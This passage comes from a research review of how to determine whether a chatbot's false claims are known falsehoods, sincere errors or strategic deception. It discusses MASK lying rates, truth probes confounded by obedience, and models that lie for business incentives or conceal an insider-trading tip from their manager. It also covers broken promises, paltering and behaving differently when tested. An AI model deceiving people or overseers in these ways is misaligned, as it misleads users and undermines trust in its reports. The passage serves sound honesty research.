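Even the smaller drop may not be due to accuracy alone. An automated evaluator judged compliance from the chatbot's first substantive reply, so in some conversations counted as compliant, the chatbot may have argued weakly later on. The chatbot may also have declined to defend the theories with the fewest true facts to support them, which would make truthful persuasion look easier than it is.

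The researchers also recruited participants for each study separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the truthful chatbot. The third study had a younger sample and was not preregistered. If its participants had simply been harder to persuade, arguments against the theories should also have become much less effective, but their effect fell by only about 2 points.

When the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, the facts favoured its side. The share of false claims from the standard GPT-4o was less than half that from the version without safeguards, yet the standard version was no less persuasive, so the additional falsehoods were apparently unnecessary for persuasion.

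After the pro-conspiracy conversations, a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the second study, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its original level. But the researchers also told participants that the first chatbot had misled them, and the corrections gave participants new reasons to reject the theory. Belief could have fallen this far even if the false claims had persuaded nobody, so the drop doesn't show that those claims caused the whole rise in belief.

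### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the truth instruction, GPT-4o raised people's belief in theories that were mostly false. The remaining false claims may explain part of this, but Costello and colleagues also point to *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, and let the listener conclude that aircraft are spraying them with chemicals today.

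In the earlier version of the paper, the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. These conversations may have covered different topics or involved different people than the rest, so the figures cannot show how much accuracy matters. But they suggest that a chatbot can promote a conspiracy theory without making many false claims.

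Any method that counts false claims will miss paltering, because a fact-checker who examines each statement separately will find nothing wrong. A mediation analysis will therefore include the effect of paltering in the direct effect of training. If a developer then trains the model to avoid false claims, the model may still mislead people with true ones.

In the earlier version, the researchers also inferred that the model's deception was "volitional rather than (or in addition to) accidental", because it could avoid false claims when told not to lie. The share of false claims fell by about three quarters with that instruction, so most of them were avoidable. But the model may have avoided them by keeping to well-known facts, without recognizing each one as false. The researchers had also given the model permission to lie in the first two studies, so its lies there are weak evidence that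 it had any deceptive aim of its own.

### Do the results conflict?

The conspiracy experiments suggest a larger benefit from falsehood than the fabrication experiment does. When the truthful chatbot still argued for the theory, it raised belief by about 4.3 points less than the standard chatbot did. Its overall share of false claims was 16.9 points lower. That is 0.25 points of persuasion for each point in the share of false claims, about twice the upper limit of 0.12 from the fabricating Llama.

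These figures are too uncertain to show a clear conflict. If the compliant conversations varied about as much as the others, sampling error alone puts the conspiracy estimate between roughly 0.1 and 0.4, which barely overlaps with the other range. The two teams also measured different things. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40, while Hackenburg and colleagues used 50 or below. Belief in a conspiracy theory also may not respond to evidence the same way as support for a policy.

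| Experiment | Topic | What the researchers changed | What the result comes closest to comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: regression | Policy issues | Model, training and instructions | False claims with true ones |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: fabrication | Policy issues | An instruction to fabricate | False claims with true ones, if the total stayed the same |
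| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy issues | Length and speed of messages | Many claims with few |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories, mostly false | An instruction to be truthful | False claims with true ones, plus weaker advocacy |
| Jones and colleagues | Questions with a correct answer | Which answer the assistant defended | False conclusions with true ones |

The difference in topic may explain much of the disagreement. A chatbot arguing about housing or taxes can usually find true evidence for either side, so it may gain little by inventing more. A chatbot arguing that the moon landing was fake has hardly any true evidence, and it may be impossible to replace its false claims with equally convincing true ones. For the same reason, it could matter whether falsehoods are added or removed. Adding them to a case that already has good evidence may not make it more persuasive,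 while removing them from a case with little else could weaken it.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In a fourth study with newer models, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write mock social media posts. Arguments against conspiracy theories had a large effect on the posts, but arguments for them had little effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

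Only the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with and without optimization for persuasion. In the conspiracy and question-answering experiments, the chatbots made false claims that the researchers had allowed. Those experiments show how false claims can affect listeners, but not whether training for persuasion would reinforce such claims. Researchers have begun to study that question with simulated audiences.

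We can roughly estimate how much the reward model's additional false claims contributed to its gain. Suppose the open models made about 5 claims per conversation without it, 30% of them false. The reward model added 1.15 claims and lowered accuracy by 2.22 percentage points, which would then mean about half a false claim more per conversation. If each false claim added the usual 0.30 points, the additional ones would account for about 0.15 points, or 6% of the gain. They would have to be several times as persuasive as an average claim to account for even a quarter of it.

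## Does the model have the right answer when it states the false one?

When GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories to Costello and colleagues' participants, it may have been mistaken, or it may have had the right facts and stated something else. Participants would read the same sentence in both cases, so measuring their opinions cannot distinguish the two. Researchers compare a model's claim with its answer to the same question in a setting that gives it no incentive to mislead.

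Even a clear result would not show whether the false claim was instrumental, because knowledge and instrumentality can occur in any combination:

| | The false claim helps to persuade | The false claim does not help |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the right answer | A chatbot claims that burglary has doubled, though it gives the correct figure to a neutral question, and the listener is convinced | The chatbot makes the same claim to a listener who ignores statistics |
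| The model lacks the right answer | Training favoured invented statistics because they persuaded people, and the model cannot tell them from real ones | The model runs out of reliable facts and gets a date wrong that no listener cares about |

A reward can therefore select sincere errors. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose between drafts, and it could favour a draft that a sincere error had made more persuasive.

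### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of whether models contradict their own answers. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

The model first receives a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation that gives it a reason to state something false. The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's *belief*. A second language model identifies the value each answer gives for the proposition, and software compares these values. Vague phrases such as "some people say" don't count as giving a value.

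Let S be the model's statement under pressure, B its belief and T the truth. MASK counts S ≠ B as a lie and B ≠ T as an inaccuracy. Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4% but the model believes it was 15%. If it states 15% under pressure, it is honest but inaccurate. If it states 11.4%, it has lied, even though the statement is true. A known falsehood, as defined in the table above, requires both S ≠ T and B = T.

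Among the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may partly explain the negative correlation with honesty. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can score higher by evading the question or having no consistent belief. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie. A normalized score avoids this by counting only examples where the model has an identifiable belief.

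More recent scores vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for its coding model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) called for such claims, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It identified these claims as false in its written reasoning but treated the requests as "low-harm".

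These were known falsehoods with no listener to persuade. They may still have served another objective, since developers also train models to follow instructions. Whether a falsehood is instrumental depends on which outcome we are considering.

MASK does not measure whether lying works. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the honesty of 12 models on MASK with how often they won a game as the secret impostor, and its exploratory analysis found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real one.

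Ren and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had replied, whether it had lied, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role and remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the MASK label in 83.6% of cases.

The paper's definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but the test assumes this intent from the situation instead of checking for it. In some examples, the test also assumes what the model believes. According to Scale AI, which helped to build the test, the prompt supplies the relevant facts in 27% of examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples have no neutral questions. The lie label then depends on the model having accepted the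 scenario as true.

### Questioning a persuasive chatbot

Researchers could apply the same method to a chatbot trained to persuade by rewriting each of its false claims as a neutral question. Many of the claims would probably turn out to be neither known falsehoods nor sincere errors. If the chatbot invents a survey, it may give a different result each time someone asks about it, much as the model that Kalai and colleagues tested gave three different birthdays. MASK would record no belief in that case, because the chatbot made a specific claim without having any stable answer, right or wrong.

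The wording of the questions also matters, because a model may be more inclined to agree when asked "Is it true that burglary has doubled?" than to volunteer the same claim when asked "How has burglary changed?" If researchers ask yes-or-no questions, they should include true claims and reversed versions of the false ones, so that they don't mistake a tendency to agree for a false belief. The courtroom study, which asked models about their own fabrications, lacked this check.

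Giving a model a task that uses a fact can reveal more than asking about the fact. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to assume that the user was a woman, or a man, but to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for translations into French, in which some verbs and adjectives agree with the speaker's gender. On new tasks of this kind, the better of their two base models used the assumed gender 78% of the time. A similar test for a persuasive chatbot might be to ask it to plan a police budget and check which burglary figure it uses.

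### Probes

A language model's internal calculations may also contain evidence about what it treats as true. As the model processes text, it produces numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers typically train the probe on statements they already know to be true or false, then apply it to the model's own claims.

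A probe may learn some other difference between the training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers. They treated the answer a model gave consistently as an assistant with no incentive to lie as its *default belief*, and tested whether probes could recover it.

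In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character prompt. The second test put true and false answers after the same character prompt. In the third test, the true answer broke an instruction that the false answer followed. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the test compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with "[11]".

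The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| How the researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On true and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| On facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
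| On the model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| On replies that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: true and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes in the table seem to have learned to detect obedience as well as truth. The new one did better because its training included questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that its perfect score in the last column is expected, because they designed the training to separate truth from obedience. They also expect that other confounders remain. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confounders, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

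When a chatbot is used to persuade, its false claims often follow its instructions and suit its role. A probe that responds to obedience instead of truth would rate these claims as true, and researchers might then mistake them for sincere errors even when the model has the right answer.

### Later answers and earlier states

A neutral question always comes in a different context from the original claim, and a model's answers can depend heavily on context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity when invited to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues suggest that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes. If so, a model may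 contradict an earlier answer without lying.

Probes have the same problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. To stop it from just tracking the expected answer, they included examples in which a user had declared "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every correct answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and comes to describe itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers to questions about the conversation as more factual than true ones, though its ratings of answers to basic science questions hardly changed.

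A researcher who checked such a probe on general knowledge would therefore find that it worked but could still misread its results on the topic of the conversation. The change did not depend on Gemma having made the claims itself, because another model had written the script. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

Researchers can copy a conversation with a chatbot, which they can't do with a person, and ask the neutral question just before the false claim, just after it, and in a new conversation. If the model gives the right answer all three times, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the false claim. If it gives the right answer only in the new conversation, the earlier discussion may have changed its answer, or the model may be keeping up a lie. Asking the question changes the context, so this method cannot recover the exact state that produced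 the claim.

### Labelling the test cases

Testing a lie detector requires examples that are definitely lies. Smith and colleagues argue that we lack such examples of *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

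Some test sets contain false answers that are hard to distinguish from reflexes. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, includes replies from models trained to answer incorrectly after a trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists a formal greeting and a man's first name among the triggers. Other Liars' Bench cases include an instruction to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply in these cases counts as a lie if the model misclassifies a statement it otherwise classifies correctly. That is reasonable evidence that the model knows the right answer, but the instruction alone could explain the false one.

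Role-play causes another difficulty. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but also described its own posture and gaze, as if writing a story. This would count as dishonest under MASK, though the model may not have been trying to fool any real person. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They caution that asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may introduce doubts that were not there before.

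It can even be unclear whether a model has asserted anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a case in which a model continued a user's draft claiming that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. The MASK judge classified the model as not committed to the claim, while the lie detector under test counted it as an assertion. The same question could arise whenever a persuasive chatbot builds on a listener's mistake.

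Cooney and colleagues tried to create clearer cases. They reviewed seven families of existing models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own, which acknowledge a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One type invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety.

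Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models *instructed* to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models newly trained to lie (chance is 0.50). A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favoured this method. They point out that the problem is partly circular, because confirming that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. Any test set built this way leaves out lies that nobody yet knows how to detect.

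### Knowledge tests in a causal study

If a chatbot reliably has the right answer, then ignorance, one common explanation for incidental error, cannot account for its false claim. A search tool will also do little to fix the error if the model already had the correct information and did not use it.

Researchers should ask the model the same questions before and after post-training. Suppose it makes one false claim per conversation before post-training and four after, and has the right answer for 0.2 and 2 of these claims respectively. Known falsehoods then account for 1.8 of the 3 additional false claims. This doesn't show that falsity made the model more persuasive. True claims might have worked just as well as those 1.8, and any benefit from falsity might have come from the other 1.2, which could include the most surprising and persuasive claims.

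An editing experiment could separately measure how much known falsehoods and other false claims contribute to persuasion. Editors would replace only the known falsehoods in one version of a message and only the other false claims in a second version, and different readers would see each. Each version would need its own placebo edits. Errors in the knowledge test would put some claims in the wrong group and make the difference between the two less clear.

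When a model has the right answer but states a falsehood that persuades people, it may not be stating the falsehood *because* it persuades them. It might instead be following an instruction, playing a role or repeating a habit from training. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what the model gains by misleading someone and see whether it still states the falsehood.

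## Does the model stop when misleading gains nothing?

If a chatbot makes a false claim because of what the listener will then believe, it should stop once the listener's belief no longer matters. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. In this sense, a falsehood can be instrumental even if it persuades no one.

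### Side effects and multiple reasons

In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

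A false belief can be a side effect too. Suppose a chatbot invents burglary statistics because precise figures earn it high ratings, and its listener ends up with a false belief about burglary. Even if the listener were going to hold that belief anyway, a vaguer, honest answer would still earn a lower rating.

The definition needs refining when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth £20 to her and the donation costs £30, donating leaves her £30 ahead. If she could have one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth £20, so she would still donate. If she could have two, keeping her money would be worth £40, so she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, guaranteed together, would make the other action at least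 as good, with no unnecessary members. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that outcome because it belongs to no such set.

A test on a chatbot can have the same problem. If false claims both win arguments and please the operator, removing one of these payoffs may not change how often the chatbot makes them, even though both payoffs contribute to the behavior.

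### From decision to outcome to utility

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as points joined by arrows, each meaning that one thing affects another. The points are the agent's decisions, its *utility* (the quantity it tries to maximize), and other variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can change its utility by influencing a variable X. Let U be the agent's utility under an optimal policy. Let U(X_d) be its utility if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, the averages of U(X_d) and U differ. Everitt and colleagues note that this corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect through X.

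Such an incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to utility. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same requirement. Bob's fire leads to the insurance payment, which leads to his utility. The fire also leads to the loss of Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to Bob's utility.

In the diagram for a persuasive chatbot, arrows run from the claim to the listener's belief and from the belief to the reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar system that recommends posts to maximize clicks and may learn to change users' opinions so that they click more. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would gain it nothing. A diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether a particular model responds to it.

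Nobody can directly observe a language model's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes how the agent behaves. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally however its environment changes, and departs from its default behaviour only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

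### Tests on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

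They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

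These demonstrations use one dialogue for each case, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond this way. None of them involves a false statement either.

### A protocol for false statements

Researchers could apply the definition to false statements by repeating the same question and changing only what a false answer would achieve. For example, the earlier chatbot claims burglary has doubled but gives the correct figure when asked a neutral question. In this test, it is arguing for longer prison sentences when a listener asks how burglary has changed. After training, a model receives no reward, so the researchers have to describe one in the prompt.

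For each condition, the table shows what would happen to the false answer if the chatbot gave it to influence the listener, if it simply stated whatever suited its side, or if it made an ordinary error.

| Condition | Given for its effect | Suits its side | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener does not know the figure, and the chatbot's score depends on the listener's opinion | Appears | Appears | Appears |
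| The listener has already seen the official figure | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The score is the same whatever the listener believes | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The chatbot now argues for shorter sentences, so the false answer hurts its case | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Reversing the goal alone would not be enough, because a chatbot that repeats whatever suits its side would also change its answer. A fixed score is a cleaner test than an informed listener, because the listener removes the benefit of misleading but also adds the risk of being caught in a lie.

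Suppose the chatbot gives the false answer in 40% of 500 conversations when its score depends on the listener's opinion, and in 12% of another 500 when its score is fixed. The drop is 28 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If nothing else changed, about 70% of the false answers in the first set depended on the stated payoff.

The remaining 12% could have several causes. Suppose the model gives the false answer to a neutral question 5% of the time, which looks like ordinary error and leaves 7 points to explain. The researchers then ask the model, in a copy of each conversation, whether its score depends on what the listener believes. In a fifth of the fixed-score conversations, it wrongly answers yes. If its false-answer rate is 40% in those conversations and 5% in the others, the overall rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12%. The model's failure to register that its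 score is fixed could then explain all 7 points.

But if the rate is 12% in both groups, misunderstanding the rule is not a good explanation. The model may be repeating a habit from training or playing the role in its prompt, or the false answer may have a second benefit that the researchers did not remove.

### False claims under a business incentive

Tests of customer-service chatbots come close to this protocol. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which covers eight kinds of service, such as refunds and health-insurance claims. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. If it answers correctly, it then talks to a simulated customer, with either an instruction to follow the policy accurately or a private business incentive. In the refund cases, the incentive prompt describes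 pressure to cut cash refunds and tells the model to avoid paying one "by any means available", but does not mention lying.

None of the 16 models with published results made false claims in more than 2.1% of conversations without the incentive. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in just over half, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did. So for some models, ignorance explains few of the false claims. But the prompt without the incentive also asked for accuracy, which may account for part of the difference. A test that matched the protocol more closely would keep the goal of avoiding refunds but make the customer's belief irrelevant to it.

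The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the chatbot. Among the 11 models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Yet the models lied in about 38% of conversations at every level of trust, so their lying may not have depended on its chance of success. However, the prompt did not tell the models how trusting the customer was, so they may have lied before they could find out.

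*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) varied the incentive more precisely. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a listener, who then chose a number. The listener wanted to match the true number, but the model's instructions gave the model a higher payoff if the listener chose a number slightly above the true one. This gap, called the bias, ranged from 0 to 0.12. With no bias, all eight models reported the true number exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01.

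The false reports disappeared when the models had nothing to gain by misleading the listener. When they did exaggerate, a trusting listener would have chosen exactly the number that suited them. But the researchers scored the messages with a simulated listener that had learned the pattern and could subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. A false statement can therefore depend on a stated incentive without improving the outcome. The models might also have just added the bias without working out how the listener would respond.

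The models were not playing the game optimally either. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium reveals only which of two intervals contains the number. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, those trained to reason step by step named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. They could be strategically vague but were not unless prompted. This suboptimal play is a problem for the behavioural definition of intention, since Ward and colleagues' proof applies only to agents that act optimally.

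A model can profit from deception without planning to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public promises about how they would act in six games, then let them choose privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two options, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where breaking the promise was profitable. Their written reasoning mostly showed no awareness of breaking a promise. A model that ignored the promise and chose the most profitable action would behave the same way.

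### Four mistakes in attributing deception

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov describes a program that tosses two coins. One decides whether the program trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it, but the coin determines the denial regardless of its effect on the listener.

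| Mistake | What researchers wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model had already made a choice, or had a reason for it, because it later reports one |
| Selection misattribution | The model favoured a false answer, when random sampling merely happened to pick it |
| Utility misattribution | The model favoured a false answer because misleading someone was useful |
| Emergence misattribution | The model developed a deceptive strategy itself, when the strategy may have come from its prompt or training |

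To study these mistakes, Shkolnikov ran experiments on two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

In a guessing game, the models saw ten options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the models could not have made different choices in different runs. Yet when asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt named option 8 as their secret choice, they gave it a probability of about 99.9%. Their explanations also matched whichever choice had already appeared in the conversation. A chatbot's later explanation of why it made a false claim is therefore weak evidence of its reason at the time.

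For selection misattribution, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a log of equipment faults. The sampling software often excluded the less likely answer. It left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about a fifth of the sampled answers in those cases were false. Some were false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities should therefore compare them instead of relying on a single sampled answer.

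### What the manager already knows

The main experiments adapted a stock-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues had used with GPT-4 in 2023. A trading system called Alpha receives a secret tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured

P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit)),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to that answer.

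In some versions of the prompt, Amy knew nothing about the trade's origin beyond Alpha's report, while in others she already knew about the tip. When the answer could not affect profits, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The preregistered comparison also found an effect, though it did not isolate cases where the answer could not affect profits. What the recipient knows can therefore affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

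The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. When "No" was the concealing answer, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When "Yes" was the concealing answer, as in "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. Part of the larger effect may be a general shift towards "No" when the prompt describes an uninformed manager. If this shift was equally strong for both kinds of question, it would account for about 26 of Gemma's 59 points and 12 of Qwen's 25, and it would cancel out when the two kinds are averaged.

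It is also unclear whether the models were responding to the chance of changing Amy's mind. Shkolnikov's follow-up varied what records Amy held and whether she would read the report, but it did not establish that they were. Telling the model that Amy knows might also affect its behavior by drawing attention to the tip.

Shkolnikov also varied whether concealment preserved or forfeited the profits. The models did not answer questions about these payoff rules reliably enough, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether money mattered. In an exploratory comparison, telling Alpha to maximize returns increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment preserved the profits, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. If the models were pursuing the stated objective, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. It may instead have led them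 to act like a type of character who conceals things.

In another exploratory test, the prompt described Alpha as fictional and gave the model a separate score of its own. The model's score had a larger effect than Alpha's profits, about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. Shkolnikov cautions that the two stakes were not comparable in size.

The final experiment tested where the deceptive strategy came from. Some prompts gave Alpha a goal and explained that naming the source of the tip would cost it the profits. Others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, and the difference remained large when the models reasoned before answering. A goal and a motive were therefore much less effective than an explicit strategy at producing this preference.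 A model that conceals something without being given a strategy may still have learned one from its training text.

### When the guarantee is not enough

A payoff-removal test works only if the model treats the payoff as gone. The models' unreliable answers about the payoff rules show that a model can get the rule wrong even when the prompt states it plainly. Researchers can ask about the rule in a copy of the conversation, but a correct answer does not prove that the rule affects what the model tells the listener. A model may also treat the guarantee as false, since a user who claims to know the official burglary figure, for example, might be bluffing.

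Changing the prompt can also change more than the incentive. In another of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The behavioural definition, applied mechanically, would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful.

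Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem when they used GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers. When they raised only a product's price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. Simulated demand rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas about 1,000 human participants bought less as it increased. Similarly, telling a chatbot that a listener already knows the burglary figure may suggest that the listener is an expert, or that someone is checking the answers.

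Gui and Toubia got better results by telling the model about the experimental design. This is risky in a test of deception, because a model that knows it is in such a test may become more honest. It is probably safer to word each condition in several ways and add control sentences that resemble the guarantee but don't change the incentive. Shkolnikov's follow-up did this with sentences about the company's quarterly figures.

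Finally, a habit can outlast the payoff that created it. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which earlier researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was instead directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, even though training had reinforced running right because it led to the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

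A payoff-removal test would show no present purpose behind a chatbot's habit of inventing statistics, even if the training reward had created that habit. To find out whether the reward created it, researchers have to change the reward and retrain the model.

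## What can retraining under a different reward show?

Naboulsi, whose study of fake citations did not establish their cause, concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove that the reward caused them. Researchers would train several copies of one starting model in the same way, except that only some copies could earn reward for falsehood.

### Four versions of the training

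Suppose researchers train a model to argue a case from a fixed list of evidence, so that they can count any factual claim without support on the list as fabricated. They need at least four versions of the training, or *arms*:

| Arm | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The change in the listener's belief |
| Fabrication penalty | The same change, minus a fixed amount for each fabricated claim |
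| Strict listener | The change in belief of a listener who ignores unsupported claims |
| Matched control | Something unrelated to persuasion, such as a formal tone |

The control is needed because a model may become less accurate after any long training, whatever the reward. The control model should get as many training steps as the other models and end up equally far from the starting model. A common measure of this distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. To estimate it, researchers have the trained model write replies, divide each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

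Here are some invented results, with every model tested on the same ordinary listener, who believes fabricated claims:

| | Fabrications per game | Shift in the listener's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward | 6.0 | 0.85 |
| Fabrication penalty | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Strict listener | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Matched control | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The outcome reward added 5 fabrications per game. The control suggests that 0.5 of these would have come with any training of that length. Another 1.0 appears when the model learns to persuade the strict listener, even though fabrication is not rewarded there. This may be because the model learns to make more claims of every kind. The remaining 3.5 appear only when fabricated claims can persuade the listener, so training probably reinforced them because they worked.

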